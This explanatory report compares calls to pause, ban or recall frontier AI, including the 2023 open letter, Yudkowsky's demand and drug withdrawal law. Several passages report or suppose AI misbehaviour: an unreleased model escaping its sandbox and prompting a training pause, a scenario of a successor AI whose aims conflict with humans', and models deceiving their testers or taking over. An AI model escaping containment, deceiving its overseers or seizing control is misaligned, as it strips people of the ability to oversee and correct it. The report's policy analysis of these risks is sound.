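# Pauses, moratoria and bans on frontier AI: what each assumes about the technology

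## What a pause, a moratorium, a ban and a recall are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI companies have called for halts to frontier AI development. The calls range from a six-month pause, proposed in a 2023 open letter, to a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

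Many of these demands present AI as a possible successor to humanity, and critics who reject that picture tend to reject the demands too. It is less clear that the demands depend on it. Governments stop the sale of drugs, ground aircraft and suspend experiments without assuming that a drug, an aircraft or a virus has intentions. If AI can be halted on similar grounds, a person can support halting it and still think of it as a machine like any other. Supporters would still have to answer the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* locate the risks of AI in its deployment rather than its development.

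### Kinds of halt

A pause is a temporary stop with an end date or a condition for resuming. Stock exchanges use one called a circuit breaker, which suspends trading for a set time after a steep fall in prices. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* that new circuit breakers followed the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. A circuit breaker gives people time to look at what is happening and assumes nothing about the aims of trading programs.

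A moratorium is a pause for a whole field, by order or by agreement, and usually lasts until rules exist. USLegal's *Moratorium Law and Legal Definition* gives the example of a state that stops executions until it has resolved questions about the death penalty. The word comes from debt law, where a moratorium delays repayment without cancelling the debt. Everyday usage is looser, and Merriam-Webster's *moratorium* entry treats "ban" as a near-synonym, with a moratorium on atomic testing as its example.

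In this report, a ban is a prohibition with no end date, whether or not it names conditions for lifting it. The treaty against antipersonnel landmines, for example, forbids its members the weapon indefinitely, although a state may leave the treaty, and five European states gave notice in 2025 that they would. A ban with a condition for lifting it can resemble a pause with a condition for resuming, but people who pause expect to resume, whereas a banned activity stays forbidden unless somebody meets the condition, which may never happen.

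Withdrawal and recall apply to products already in use. A supermarket withdraws a brand of baby formula when it clears it from the shelves, and a carmaker recalls cars when it calls them in to replace a faulty airbag. American food and drug law defines the terms differently. Under eCFR's *Title 21*, the current text of the federal rules, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law seriously enough for the regulator to take legal action. A "market withdrawal" covers only minor violations or none, such as routine stock rotation, so removing a dangerous drug from sale may legally count as a recall even though it is a withdrawal in ordinary speech. The rules use a separate term, "stock recovery", for goods that never left the firm's control. That distinction fits AI models badly, because a company may use a model internally for months before any customer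 sees it, whereas tins in a warehouse do no harm while they are stored.

### Where a halt can strike

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, describes the steps in building a frontier model. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from that data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They then add filters, a chat window, web access and other software to make a usable system, deploy it, and keep updating it.

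Pre-training is the easiest step for outsiders to control because it needs so many chips. This is one reason legal thresholds often refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But a limit on large pre-training runs would not stop models from improving. Developers have recently made more of their gains by training models to reason step by step and letting them compute for longer on each question. They can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. This method, called distillation, requires a stronger model, so a halt at the frontier would also limit how much followers could gain from it.

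A company can choose to stop training its models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

AI companies use their models internally between training and release. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will also be used there first. Outsiders know little about this stage. A halt can also happen during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing access to a model in limited internal use after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

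A company can release a model by running it on its own computers and letting customers use it over the internet, or by publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download. It can recall the first kind in an afternoon by switching the model off, but it cannot recall the second because it has no way to retrieve the downloaded copies.

A halt at one stage may have no effect at another, or may do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back releases while internal work continues would widen the gap between what companies have and what the public has seen, give society less chance to understand the technology and react to it, and keep the strongest models available to fewer people. Anyone who thinks the main danger lies inside the company will therefore want to halt training or internal use.

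### Three framings

*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of metaphors in AI policy, lists 55 ways of describing AI, from "stochastic parrot" to "god-like AI". Three broad framings are enough to sort the arguments about halts.

In the successor framing, advanced AI is a new kind of agent that could displace humans as the dominant actor. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject this framing, say it treats AI as "akin to a separate species". Some of the people closest to the work hold views similar to it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 when early results persuaded him that he would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime", though such machines would not necessarily displace humans. The full framing appears in the scenario AI 2027, which *Beware delaying public deployment* takes as its reference. In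 that scenario, an AI system automates AI research and builds a successor whose aims conflict with those of humans, and by December 2027 company and government leaders defer to that successor. People would have to intervene before that point, years before anything visibly terrible happened.

The product framing treats AI as something that people make, sell and use, and whose defects they are responsible for. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view. They write that developers and deployers should have "the primary responsibility for mitigating accidents", with regulation filling the gaps that market pressure leaves. This framing allows for halts. Their example is the self-driving car company Cruise, which lost its licence after a worse safety record than its rival Waymo's, and they credit the threat of revocation with keeping other companies careful. The framing deals less well with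 dangers that arise before a product is sold. The Institute for Law & AI survey lists this as a known weakness of product safety law as a model for AI, along with its poor fit for harms to fundamental rights that are hard to describe as injuries to a consumer.

Under the hazard framing, AI is a dangerous process or substance that may escape or be misused, like a laboratory virus or nuclear material. This framing doesn't require AI to have aims. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues this way. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wants to place duties on companies whose models might be able to automate AI research or make sophisticated biological weapons, and wants independent experts to scrutinise those companies' precautions. On this argument, a company that builds such a model in secret exposes people to a risk without their knowledge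 or consent, just as it would if it were culturing smallpox.

### When a demand presupposes a framing

A framing may appear only in the rhetoric of a demand, but rhetoric has effects. In a 2011 experiment described in the Institute for Law & AI survey, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, though a majority of both groups preferred policing and punishment. A vivid image can change how many people support a policy without being the reason for the policy. A petition that opens with rebellious machines may still be based on ordinary evidence about accidents.

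A framing may also be the writers' motive. Someone who lost a brother in a car crash may campaign for seat belts out of grief, but the case for seat belts does not depend on that grief. Lawyers call it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people settle on a policy without agreeing on why. One person may sign an AI petition for fear of a machine takeover and another for fear of terrorists, and both can sincerely support exactly what it says.

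A demand presupposes a framing only if the demand does not follow without that framing. In that case, a reader who rejects the framing has been given no reason to accept the demand.

The substitution test checks for this. It removes from the stated reasons for a demand every claim that AI may become an independent actor, meaning that it may form its own aims, deceive its makers to pursue them, resist shutdown or take over. It keeps every claim that would apply equally well to a faulty product or a dangerous process. The question is then whether the remaining reasons still support the same demand, at the same stage and for the same length of time.

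Suppose a group of doctors petitions a government to forbid, for one year, every training run above a set amount of compute. They give four reasons. In tests, recent models gave novices real help with growing a dangerous virus. Developers cannot tell before a run ends what the finished model will be able to do. Thieves could copy a model that its developer never released. A model more intelligent than its developers might deceive them and eventually take decisions away from people.

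The test removes the claim about deception and takeover. The petition's other reasons still support a stop, specifically at the training stage, because withholding release does not protect models from theft. They give only weak support for a one-year limit, since the risks of theft and of models helping someone make a virus will remain after twelve months. They better support a stop that lasts until companies can protect their models and keep them from giving such help.

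If the doctors instead asked for a permanent ban that no safeguard could lift, their argument would not support it without the takeover claim, because better security and reliable refusals would address the remaining worries. They could still defend the ban by arguing that such safeguards are impossible, but that would be a new argument and hard to establish. The takeover claim gives the ban more support, because safety tests are weak evidence about a model that can deceive its testers. The permanent ban therefore relies on the successor framing, unlike the one-year version.

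Some claims are hard to sort this way. One is METR's concern about models that automate AI research, because the same process drives the plot of AI 2027. A fair test keeps the claim that research could speed up beyond anyone's ability to check it, because that describes a process, and deletes the claim that the resulting models would pursue their own ends. A demand that passes the test may still be unwise. It may cost too much or be impossible to enforce, and the reason left after deleting the worst outcome may support it much less strongly.

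### Six features of a halt

Demands that sound alike can differ in what they would stop and for how long. Six features distinguish them, and the doctors' one-year petition illustrates these features.

| Feature | What to look for | The doctors' petition |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event, finding or forecast that sets off the halt | Tests in which models helped novices with a virus |
| Stage | Training, internal use or release | Training |
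| Reach | One model, one company, one country or the world | All developers in one country, above a compute threshold |
| Burden of proof | Who must prove what | Nobody must prove anything |
| Lifting | A date, a condition or nothing | The end of the year |
| Reversibility | Whether people could undo the harm afterwards | No: a stolen copy stays stolen |

The burden of proof can fall on the regulator or the developer. In an American recall, the product is already on sale, and the case for removing it rests on the regulator's judgement that it breaks the law. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes putting the burden on developers. They would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and ideally a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear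 power require. While the evidence is unclear, work would stop under OpenAI's proposal but continue under the recall rule.

Reversibility often decides how much evidence people ask for before they act. The recall rules in eCFR grade dangers partly in this way. Class I covers a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, while class II includes harm that is "temporary or medically reversible". People can wait for damage they can repair and then respond, but to prevent irreversible damage they have to call a halt early, on weaker evidence, and the halt will sometimes turn out to have been unnecessary. The successor framing implies irreversible harm almost by definition, since humans who had lost control could not order a recall. But an engineered virus that has spread, or a set of model parameters that thousands of people have downloaded, cannot be recalled either, and this does not depend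 on the virus or the model having aims.

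## The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause

The campaign for a halt became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed the letter, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

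### What the signatories asked for

The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop, immediately and for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up safeguards including dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, certification, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

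The proposed pause was narrow, applying to training but not to release. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explains that it would not affect AI research in general or systems already on the market, and that only a very small group of companies could train the models it covered. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale, and anyone could have kept building products with it.

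The letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" had no fixed meaning. Its FAQ suggests measuring power by training compute and stopping runs above a threshold, but gives no number. Elsewhere the FAQ says "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a smaller model trained on more data can use more compute.

The end of the pause was vaguer still, since "at least" six months sets a minimum but no maximum. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described a pause lasting until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. On that reading the six months hardly matter, because the pause ends only when developers prove they have met that standard, which they may never manage to do. Someone who wanted a six-month pause and someone who wanted something close to a ban could therefore both sign the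 letter. The institute conceded that policymakers might not complete its recommendations within six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they made a start.

### Propaganda, jobs and "nonhuman minds"

The letter's case for a pause rests largely on four questions that begin "Should we": whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

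The letter's warnings about propaganda and job loss don't assume that AI will become humanity's successor. People spread propaganda for their own purposes, and a language model makes it cheaper to produce. Falsehoods that a model produces without anyone intending them are a product defect. Employers automate jobs, and the machine needs only the skill to do the work. Automating *all* jobs would take a great deal of skill, and a reader may doubt that any machine will have it, but that doubt is about ability, not about whether AI has aims.

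The letter's question about nonhuman minds matches the successor framing almost word for word. The reference to loss of control is harder to classify. It reads as the same fear because it comes straight after the question about nonhuman minds, but people can also lose control of their civilisation to a handful of companies. The letter's next sentence suggests this second reading, since it objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". That objection is about who decides, and it would apply equally to other technologies, such as a new pesticide.

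The same mixture appears in the letter's best-known passage, which describes "digital minds" that nobody "can understand, predict, or reliably control". With "systems" in place of "minds", the passage would describe a poorly understood industrial process. The letter's first footnote lists twelve works, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI, but also a study of language models' effects on the labour market and the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose authors soon objected to the letter.

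Most of the letter's demands come from ordinary product regulation. Governments already require audits and certificates for lifts and hold manufacturers liable for faulty ones. The exception is the demand that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, where the prosecutor has to meet the standard, whereas here the developer would have to meet it. The letter claims ample legal precedent in a footnote, but its example is a much more lenient OECD principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A car can meet the OECD's standard, but no car or drug is safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

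### What survives the substitution test

Under this test, the concern about nonhuman minds drops out, along with whatever part of the loss-of-control question depends on it. The concerns about propaganda, job loss, unaccountable company leaders, the race between laboratories and the unpredictability of new models remain. The FAQ and the policy paper give more reasons of this kind. For instance, researchers showed in 2022 that a model meant for designing medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons, and somebody leaked Meta's language model LLaMA onto the internet in early March 2023.

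| Demand | Reasons that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, certification, liability, watermarks | Faulty output, fraud, propaganda | Survives in full |
| New regulators and tracking of compute | Help with weapons, abilities that surprise developers | Survives |
| Pause on training above GPT-4 | Surprising abilities, leaks, time to write rules | Survives with less force |
| Systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Survives only for the gravest dangers |

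The letter's concerns about propaganda and job loss do little to support a pause, because models already in use cause those harms and the organisers had exempted such models. Narayanan and Kapoor argued within days, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, that pausing new development does nothing about the harm from models already deployed.

A halt to training needs a reason that applies before release. Unpredictable abilities and theft are the two hazard arguments that remain, as in the doctors' petition. They support checks before each large run, and the policy paper recommends a risk assessment that a company would have to complete before it could use large amounts of specialised computing power. But they do not obviously require everyone to stop at once. The organisers justified that by arguing that legislators move more slowly than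 laboratories, so a pause would let the rules catch up. This argument does not depend on a successor either, but it will persuade only people who think the next model or two could do serious damage before any rules arrive.

The successor claim makes the pause much more urgent, because a model that might escape its developers' control could do harm without anyone selling or stealing it. Someone who doesn't accept that claim can still favour the pause, but could reasonably prefer a system of permits.

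Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, met the same difficulty in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves drugs. Albergotti objected that an AI would have to exist before anyone could test it, and that might be too late. Tegmark replied by comparing AI development to work in biosafety laboratories. If scientists work on an airborne bird flu that kills 90% of the people who catch it, he said, governments regulate the research itself, long before there is anything to sell. He had moved from the product framing to the hazard framing, which gave him a reason to control development. Tegmark also sees AI as a successor, and earlier in the interview he cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect to lose control to machines that outsmart them, but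 his answer about bird flu did not depend on that view.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Most did not believe in the apocalyptic scenario. Their worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, bad engineering, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

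Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, found a similar attitude in Padhraic Smyth, a computer scientist at its Irvine campus who had signed. Smyth wanted certification and audits before companies released more such models, and pointed out that cars must pass stringent safety tests and drugs must go through clinical trials. His colleague Sameer Singh also thought the models dangerous but did not sign. He worried less about the dangers the letter stressed than that the models seemed intelligent enough for people to rely on them in critical applications but were not reliable enough for such use.

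Struckman and Kupiec's sample is small and self-selected, but it is good evidence that many people signed without accepting the successor framing. It is weaker evidence that a pause can be justified without that framing, because almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause, and more than a few thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. Respondents signed to slow the race, to prod regulators or to get the public's attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

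One interviewee, Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, did give a reason for stopping that passes the test. He observed that engineers normally try something, see what goes wrong and revise it, whereas with AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". His argument is about irreversible harm and would apply equally to a virus.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

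The paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 about the harms of ever larger language models. Its title compares these models to parrots because they produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. The open letter cited the paper, and on 31 March 2023 the paper's four listed authors responded. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but rejected how it portrayed AI.

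Gebru and colleagues objected mainly to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that it inflates what the systems can do and persuades people that there is a sentient being behind the text. As a result, they said, people trust the output too readily and blame the systems for harm, when accountability belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They traced the language to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority, which in their opinion draws attention away from people whom AI companies are harming now. They named three current harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media are proliferating and reproduce oppression, and power is becoming concentrated among a few people.

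Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation that enforces transparency instead of a pause. They argued that companies should have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model architectures, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and the workers who filter toxic output, to have a say. A pause would change only the speed of the race to build larger models, and Gebru and colleagues denied that this race is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

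Gebru and colleagues' criticism of the letter was partly unfair. They wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, although it asked for tools to identify synthetic media, which they praised, and for liability, which resembles what they wanted. They were right about exploited workers and taken data, because the letter mentions neither. Models have since become far more capable than GPT-4, which weakens the charge of exaggeration, but the argument about accountability does not depend on how capable the models are. The organisers' own policy paper gives that argument some support, because it raises the question of whether a harmful decision might be the fault of the developer, the deployer, the owner, the user "or the AI system itself". However, the paper recommends that developers of general-purpose systems be strictly liable, meaning liable even if nobody can prove that they were careless,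 and Gebru and colleagues could accept that remedy.

People who treat AI as a product can also call for a halt. In the same month, Murray reports, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and suspend sales of large language models. The commission protects consumers, so complaining to it means treating a language model as a product. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, also signed the open letter, so he was asking for halts at two stages, training and sale.

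Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, objected to it for a different reason. She had argued that present-day AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. The Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her: "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks." If she is right, even some catastrophic risks belong under the product or hazard framing. Tegmark replied that citing a researcher implied her support only for the sentence in question, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter, which also cites his work.

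### Enforcement and rivals

Many people who liked the idea of a pause doubted that anyone could enforce it. The organisers had asked for a verifiable pause but had not said who would verify it or what the penalty for cheating would be. Pierre Baldi, another computer scientist at Irvine, signed on the first day but told Murray he was unsure whether a real pause could work worldwide. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

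In their AI Snake Oil post, Narayanan and Kapoor accused the letter's organisers of a "containment mindset" borrowed from nuclear weapons. Language models cost far less to build than bombs, many people know how to build them, and a four-gigabyte model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They also thought that new abilities and risks would come mainly from connecting models to other software, which a limit on model size would not prevent. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application.

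The organisers' best answer, given in their policy paper, was that frontier training needs many specialised chips and the supply chain for them was highly centralised. Governments could therefore monitor data centres, make chip sellers check their customers and require chips that alert a regulator to an unauthorised run. Tegmark told Albergotti that the largest data centres are visible from space. This meets part of the objection, because although nobody could contain a model that fits on a laptop, the pause concerned models that only a few companies could train. The organisers knew that companies could evade such controls. They noted in the paper that Chinese companies had got round American export restrictions by renting chips in the cloud, and Tegmark found the trend towards smaller, more efficient models "even more scary".

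Others suspected that the pause would help companies that had fallen behind. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post written soon after the letter, complains that a limit set at GPT-4 mainly targets OpenAI and gives its competitors, including companies where some signatories worked, time to improve their own models. The organisers' own policy paper estimates that OpenAI used about 700% more compute for GPT-4 than DeepMind had used for the next closest model, so OpenAI would have had to stop while everyone else could have trained up to its level. Musk's signature added to the suspicion, since his foundation is a major donor to the institute. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting and that "This is not about one company".

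The Future of Life Institute argued in its FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first argument holds only for a short pause. If the pause lasts until developers can prove their systems safe, rivals who ignore it will have plenty of time to catch up. The organisers are then left with the second argument, which depends much more on the successor framing.

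### Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that he had not signed the letter because it asked for far too little. A six-month moratorium would be better than none, he wrote, but the organisers were worried about "human-competitive" intelligence, and the real danger would come after AI passed human intelligence. He expected the first such system, if built under anything like present conditions, to kill everyone on Earth. He argued that it would do so out of indifference rather than hatred, because it would have other uses for the atoms people are made of.

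From this he drew demands of another order:

- a worldwide and indefinite stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
- the closure of all large clusters of the chips used for training;
- a ceiling on training compute, which governments would lower as algorithms became more efficient;
- the tracking of every such chip sold;
- a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

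Many readers took the last demand as a proposal for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky later clarified that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation.

He called this a moratorium, but it is a ban because it has no end date. He wanted one because he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years and that people would not get a second attempt. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because people are still alive to study it, but he expected a failure with superhuman AI to leave no survivors.

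Yudkowsky's case depends almost entirely on the takeover claim. His one other argument was that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and that people who cannot tell do not know what they are doing and should stop. That is a reason for caution, and perhaps for a pause, but not for risking nuclear war. In his clarifications, he presented the policy as what it would take to survive *if* a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, and he did not expect governments to adopt it. A reader who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the airstrikes, but could consistently support the six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought inadequate.

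### After six months

No laboratory paused. Hurst (2023) noted in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that more companies had instead joined the race, with Meta releasing Llama 2 and Anthropic releasing Claude 2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but this was OpenAI's own schedule and nobody outside the company could verify it.

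Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation and listed later developments: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. The letter clearly had some influence, since it was cited in a Senate hearing and the European Parliament sent a formal reply. It is hard to know how much of the rest it caused, because the EU had been working on its law well before March 2023 and the success of ChatGPT would have worried politicians anyway.

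Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, conceded that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed.

By then the organisers were recommending a register of large computing facilities, audits, and licences that a company would get only by proving its system safe before deployment. These resemble the rules for drugs and apply mostly at release, which the pause had not covered. Meanwhile, some signatories had begun to describe AI as alien, though the licensing proposals did not depend on that idea. In the same September statement, Russell compared the arrival of advanced AI to an email from an alien civilisation announcing its visit, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI "an alien intelligence" that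 might take control of the planet.

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) cited three further developments in *The Pause Letter*: an American executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. But he wrote that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on them.

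## Drug withdrawals, clinical holds and product recalls

Tegmark's "FDA for AI" would copy the US Food and Drug Administration, which can stop a drug during human trials, when the maker applies to sell it, or at any time after it goes on sale. At each stage, the maker bears much of the burden of proof.

### Stopping a drug before and after sale

Under section 355 of the federal food and drug statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without approval. The applicant must submit full reports of its tests. The government must refuse approval if those tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is too little information to tell. The applicant therefore has the burden of showing that the drug is safe, and must also provide substantial evidence, normally from well-controlled trials,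 that it works.

No company can produce such evidence without giving an unapproved drug to people, so the law allows trials under conditions. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, sends the FDA its trial design, the drug's chemistry and the results of laboratory and animal tests, and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA objects by ordering a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risk. When the FDA puts a running trial on hold, no new participants may receive the drug, and those already enrolled normally stop taking it. The trial can resume only after the sponsor has answered every deficiency in writing and the agency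 has agreed.

A clinical hold is a pause with a condition for resuming but no end date. The FDA has to explain a hold in writing within 30 days, so it bears some of the burden of justification. But missing information is enough reason for a hold, so a sponsor cannot run a trial without showing that it is reasonably safe.

Makers have somewhat more protection after approval, because the government needs new evidence to withdraw an approval and must offer the maker a hearing. But it only has to show that the new evidence, taken together with the old, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe"; it does not have to prove the drug dangerous. Under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA may also tell a maker that a problem is serious and ask it to give up the hearing and remove the drug voluntarily.

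If the health secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary may not delegate this power. In 1977 the secretary used it to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug. According to Quimbee's *Forsham v. Califano*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed, the secretary cited bans abroad, several diabetes clinics' decision to stop using the drug, and studies suggesting that it could kill several people a month. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONEOXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER* gives the estimated risk as 60 to 1,000 deaths per million users. A later secretary, Margaret Heckler, left two anti-inflammatory drugs on sale when the FDA's best estimate was 16 deaths per million. Officials have therefore given "imminent hazard" a rough numerical meaning,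 case by case.

Section 355's controls begin when somebody proposes to give a new drug to people, because a drug can't poison people until they take it. A chemist does not need approval under the section to make a new molecule or feed it to rats. But an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The escape that led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 involved an unreleased model. A close copy of drug law would begin too late for anyone worried about that stage, unless it treated internal use like a human trial.

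### Rofecoxib and the trial that ended it

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) for arthritis and other conditions from May 1999 to September 2004. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a study of whether anyone could have spotted the drug's dangers sooner.

The decisive evidence came incidentally from the APPROVe trial, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Researchers randomly assigned almost 2,600 people who had already had adenomas to take either 25 milligrams of rofecoxib or a placebo daily for three years. The review *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention* gives a relative risk of 0.76 for new adenomas, meaning they were 24% less likely in people taking rofecoxib.

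The same people had more heart attacks and strokes. *Protective Effects of Long-Term Usage of Cyclo-Oxygenase-2 Inhibitors on Colorectal Cancer* reports that 46 patients on rofecoxib had a thrombotic event (one caused by a blood clot), compared with 26 on placebo. The rofecoxib group was followed for 3,059 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient followed for one year), so the rate was 1.50 events per 100 patient-years. The relative risk was 1.92, which implies a rate of about 0.78 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval was 1.19 to 3.11, so the true increase could have been as small as a fifth or as large as a tripling.

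The difference between the two rates, 0.72 per 100 patient-years, means about one extra event for every 140 people who take the drug for a year. A doctor with 140 such patients would see two events on average instead of one, and would have no reason to blame the drug, because heart attacks are common at the age when people get arthritis. Regulators mostly learn of side effects from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. *Early Identification* notes that such reporting misses more than 90% of serious reactions and is especially poor at detecting events that are common anyway. Detecting rofecoxib's harm required a comparison with a placebo group.

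Evidence of the risk had appeared in 2000, when the VIGOR trial compared a double dose of rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks among 4,047 patients on rofecoxib and 4 among 4,029 on naproxen, after an average of about seven months. Because the trial had no placebo group, the difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for almost four more years, until APPROVe ruled out that explanation and Merck voluntarily withdrew the drug.

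The wording of the statute arguably allowed the FDA to act on VIGOR, since new evidence had put the drug's safety in doubt. Doubt keeps an unapproved drug off the market by default, but once a popular drug has been approved, someone has to decide that the doubt is large enough to take it away from the people using it.

### Natalizumab and the evidence that brought it back

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody used to treat multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on an accelerated schedule. According to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*, the agency relied on one-year results from two trials.

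Then three trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by a dormant virus that reactivates in people with weakened immunity. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* reports that two had multiple sclerosis, one had Crohn's disease, and two of the three died. The maker, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug in February 2005, about three months after approval. Three cases settled the matter faster than dozens of heart attacks had for rofecoxib, because PML is so rare that nobody could attribute three cases to coincidence.

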